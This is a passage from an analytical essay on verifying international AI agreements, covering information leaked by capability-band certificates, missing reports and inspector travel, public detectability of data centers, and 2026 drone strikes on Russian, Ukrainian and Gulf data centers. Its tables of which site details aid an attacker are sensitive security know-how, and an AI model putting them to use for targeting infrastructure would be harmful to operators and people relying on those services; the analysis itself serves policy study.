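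A state's models will improve, though, and a change of band briefly reveals much more than the band itself. Suppose the certifier reports every month whether the state's best model has a time horizon above or below 100 hours. If the report changes from "below" to "above" in June, and horizons grow steadily and double every 3.6 months, the model's horizon must be between 100 and 121 hours. A rival can then estimate when it will reach 400. In practice progress comes in jumps, so the estimate would be rougher, but still much more informative than knowing only that the horizon is above 100 hours.

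A rival can also compare two certificates that cover slightly different things. If the certifier can't confirm that five sites stayed below the limit but does confirm it for four of them, the rival can infer that the large run was at the fifth. To avoid this, the certifier should issue one certificate for all declared sites and refuse to issue separate ones for regions or companies, however harmless each looks.

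### Silence and travel

A missing certificate is informative too. Suppose a relying state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has crossed the threshold. A state that has crossed it never gets a certificate, while one that hasn't fails to get one on time in 2 percent of periods because of technical faults. If no certificate arrives, the probability that the rival has crossed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72 percent

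A single late certificate can make an unlikely crossing of the threshold seem likely. To reduce this effect, the two states could agree to skip certificates for some periods, chosen at random. If a fifth of honest periods had no certificate, a missing one would raise the probability of a crossing to only 21 percent. But a state that had crossed the threshold could then withhold its certificates for a while without standing out. It would be better to agree on a procedure for faults, with a deadline for repairs and a quick visit if the state misses it.

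Making certificates voluntary would not protect a state that wanted to keep quiet, because states with reassuring results would publish them and rivals would assume the worst about any state that didn't.

Inspectors can reveal sites by traveling to them. Their flights, hired cars and phones leave traces, and a satellite may photograph the convoy. If inspectors visit 40 large data centers but keep returning to two of them, those two probably matter most. Visiting all 40 every quarter would hide the pattern but would take 160 visits a year. The certifier could also station inspectors at a site. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Resident inspectors don't reveal anything by traveling, but they learn a site's routines in detail. Remote sensors avoid much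 of this problem, and institutional inspectors in the Uppsala treaty data used them eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did.

### When "close" invites an attack

The most dangerous leak may be a correct answer. If a rival would attack when it thought the program was more likely than not to be close to the threshold, a certificate that is always accurate could provoke an attack by confirming that the program is close.

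If the rival starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the program is close, it will wait. A certificate can't make the state any safer, and there is a 20 percent chance that it will show the program is close and provoke an attack. If the rival starts at 60 percent, it will attack without a certificate, and there is a 40 percent chance that a certificate will prevent this. So certification helps a state most when its rival is already inclined to attack, and can harm a state whose rival would otherwise have waited.

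The example leaves out some benefits. A rival that thinks the chance is 20 percent today may think it is 60 percent next year, and the certifier can't set up a monitoring system in a week. A state that knows a "close" result would be dangerous also has a reason to slow down before it gets one. But the result does add a deadline to what the attacker already knows. Daley therefore expects warning to be most useful when neither side thinks a temporary lead will last, but the same warning may start a war if both sides think it will.

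Wagman suggests requiring a state to slow or pause specified work when agreed indicators show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. A "close" result would then start a pause that the rival could verify, which would give the rival a better alternative to attacking than waiting. Without such an obligation, it is hard to see why a state would agree to a "close" band at all.

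### Bands, dates and delays

Fixed bands prevent a rival from working out a state's position by asking repeated questions, but they make the certificate less reassuring. A cautious rival has to assume that the state is at the top of its band. Suppose the lowest band covers every model below 100 hours and the state's best model is at 20. The rival has to plan as though the model were just under 100, which is about 2.3 doublings higher. At 3.6 months per doubling, that assumption understates the state's distance from the threshold by more than eight months. Narrower bands would reduce this error but reveal more about the state's progress.

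Reporting on fixed dates prevents the rival from asking when an answer would reveal the most, such as the week after a new data center opens. It also stops people from reading anything into the choice of date. The drawback is that in a crisis, when the rival most wants an answer, the next one may be two months away. The agreement could allow one or two extra requests a year. The certified state would learn from each request that its rival was worried, which might be useful to both of them. The certifier should still choose the dates of its own checks at random, so that the certified state can't prepare for them.

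Delaying the certificate makes it less useful for timing a strike, but also less useful as a warning. In the earlier example, a model had to test below about 63 hours to qualify for a three-month certificate. A two-month delay would lower this limit to about 43 hours, so more programs would fail to qualify even though they had not become more dangerous.

The certifier could announce violations at once and delay only the good news, but the delay would then hide very little, because a rival that knew the policy could infer compliance from each day without an announcement. For most states, the best compromise is probably a regular certificate on a fixed date, with two or three wide bands and no delay. A delay makes more sense for supporting information, such as a yearly count of inspectors' visits.

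### What outsiders can already see

These precautions are worthwhile only for facts that a rival can't easily get elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to find data centers without the owner's permission. Commercial satellites can show objects less than a meter across, including cooling units and equipment on the move, and infrared cameras can detect heat. Governments can also study power use, customs records and large purchases of chips.

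An owner can hide a site by building it underground, putting it inside a power plant, or pumping its heat into a lake or the sea. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site becomes detectable at about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and the paper says that active concealment needs more study. A single site would need about three times as many chips to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a rival would have a good chance of finding it unless the owner worked hard to hide it.

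Companies and local governments also publish a lot. In the United States, developers generally need permits for a large grid connection or a row of diesel generators, and the applications often include the capacity. These applications get more attention than they used to because opposition to data centers has grown in many American communities. The size of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, ten square miles, was public before Iran threatened it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* links to the website of Yandex, the Russian internet company, for the location of its supercomputers and the type of chips they used.

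Public figures still leave out what a certificate would cover. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that a Yandex site in Kaluga has 63 megawatts of power. If a modern AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, that is enough for at most 45,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. But the power figure doesn't show how many AI chips the site has, or whether it is training a model or storing e-mail. A rival with only public information might well assume that all the power goes to AI chips training a model.

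### The attacks of 2026

Several governments attacked data centers in 2026 without help from a certifier. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore access to the data and resources at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered using backups or other regions.

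Russia struck data centers in Kyiv in late September. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that one company, Datagroup, kept all its services running from backup sites. Another, Cosmonova, had to shut down its center, which interrupted several television channels.

Ukraine then hit five Russian sites in 11 days, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026):

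| Date in October 2026 | Place | Owner or main user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank |
| 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network |

The Sasovo site held two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years. One Russian internet activist told the Associated Press that the attacks had set the country far behind in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expected little effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind. But it thought Russia would struggle to replace its American chips. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that the industry was already short of chips and electricity.

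These attacks were not clear cases of preventive sabotage. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the October campaign appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, but Russia was far from a decisive lead. The attacks are good evidence that a government can cripple a large data center with cheap drones, but much weaker evidence about whether one nuclear power would do this to another in peacetime.

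### What secrecy still protects

Attackers can find most large data centers anyway, so a certifier protects little by keeping their addresses secret. The exceptions are small sites, buried sites, and containers like those Harack and colleagues propose. For the rest, the secrets worth protecting are inside the buildings and in the operators' plans.

| Detail | What outsiders can often find | What secrecy can still protect |
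| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites and their layout | Buildings, and sometimes their total power | Which hall does which work |
| Power and cooling links | Transformers, generators and cooling units outdoors | Internal connections and stocks of spare parts |
| Software flaws | Weak points in systems that face the internet | Flaws in internal systems |
| Key staff | Well-known researchers | Who can stop a run or open the model files |
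| Training data and model files | Very little | Where the copies are and how to reach them |
| Timing of training runs | Large changes in heat or power use | When a particular run starts and finishes |
| Backup plans | What the company says about them | How many sites it can lose before services fail |

Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outside, where satellites can photograph it, so walls and air defenses protect it more than secrecy does. Brookings warns that even those defenses may not stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

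Backup plans deserve more protection than they usually get. Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, according to Fortune, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Whether or not Ukraine knew about the drills, an attacker who did would know that one strike might achieve little and that three might overwhelm the company. A certifier that checks the size of training runs doesn't need such plans, so the certified state should keep them out of the certifier's files.
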